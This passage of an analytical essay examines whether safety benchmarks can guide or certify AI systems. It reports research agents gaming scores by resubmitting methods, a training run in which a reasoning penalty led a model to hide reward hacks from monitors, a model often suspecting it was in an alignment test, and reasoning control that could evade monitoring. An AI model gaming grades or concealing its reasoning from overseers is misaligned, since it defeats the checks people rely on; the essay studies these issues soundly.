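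The agents also beat human researchers, though the comparison was uneven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the gap on deception in one run, while the methods of six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure was the best of more than 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

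In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This trial is weaker evidence of transfer because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit used for the final score.

Together, these experiments are the best evidence against the broad version of the such-that argument. Benchmark-driven research seems to work for failures that people can already describe and test in several ways, and Chen and colleagues don't claim more than that. They didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and their agents had no score to improve where no benchmark exists.

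Such gaps are easy to miss. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model evade monitoring. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it didn't exist yet.

Automation could even make matters worse where people have to judge the research themselves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so ten studies that agree would add little evidence. They fear "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments", even from agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. This is an argument about future systems rather than an experimental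 result, but it is consistent with how hill-climbing works.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

A Google training run shows how a safety proxy can improve while the problem gets worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or other models check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly.

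Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone counting them. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also became 26% more common, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

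*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People who overfit a capability benchmark mostly waste their own effort and can collect new test data, but the training in this case damaged a source of information that other safety checks depend on.

Another problem arises when a model realises it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but a good score on such a test can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it suspects a test.

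Researchers can sometimes investigate whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more. Interpretability may therefore help people judge how far to trust a safety score, a use that a leaderboard of steering methods wouldn't reveal.

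Capability tests suffer less from this problem. A model that proves a hard theorem during a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it detects the test, though it could still hide other abilities. A model that deceives no one during a test has shown only that it can be honest. To call it safe is to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried, some of which may look nothing like a test.

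### Guiding research and certifying systems

How much these problems matter depends on what people use a score for. *Compass and certificate*, by Sanmi Koyejo, distinguishes using a benchmark to guide research from using it to certify that a system is ready. Koyejo also co-wrote the papers by Lotfi and colleagues and Desai and colleagues, so this isn't an independent source, but the distinction is useful regardless of those papers' merits. A benchmark used as a guide only has to point research in roughly the right direction. ImageNet did this, since every model scored lower on the Berkeley group's new pictures but the models' ranking barely changed. A benchmark used for certification needs the score itself to correspond to something, such as a known failure rate in actual use.

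The harm from a misleading score also falls on different people. A research team that follows one usually loses some time and computing, but if a regulator or hospital approves an unsafe system because of one, members of the public are harmed. Koyejo adds that a product team can try a system on its own members before relying on it, while a regulator often can't. Koyejo also says that companies will optimise for any threshold that gets into a rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that safety scores depend on how the evaluator runs the test, so if an audit has a pass mark, the way the test is run could decide whether a system passes. Lotfi and colleagues warn that benchmark practices are already entering AI regulation, where they will be much harder to revise.

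Even a perfect score on a sound test shows less than people may expect. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. The usual 95% confidence limit therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which may not hold if the model can recognise tests.

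The same score can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not the other. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used guided agents to methods that also worked elsewhere, but they don't measure how often the improved models would deceive real users. Certificates exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices. Koyejo considers an equivalent for general-purpose AI an open problem, because it would need measurements that predict how a system behaves in actual use. Developers could begin by publishing how often their released models cause specific kinds of harm, so that outsiders could check whether the models with better safety scores had caused less of it.
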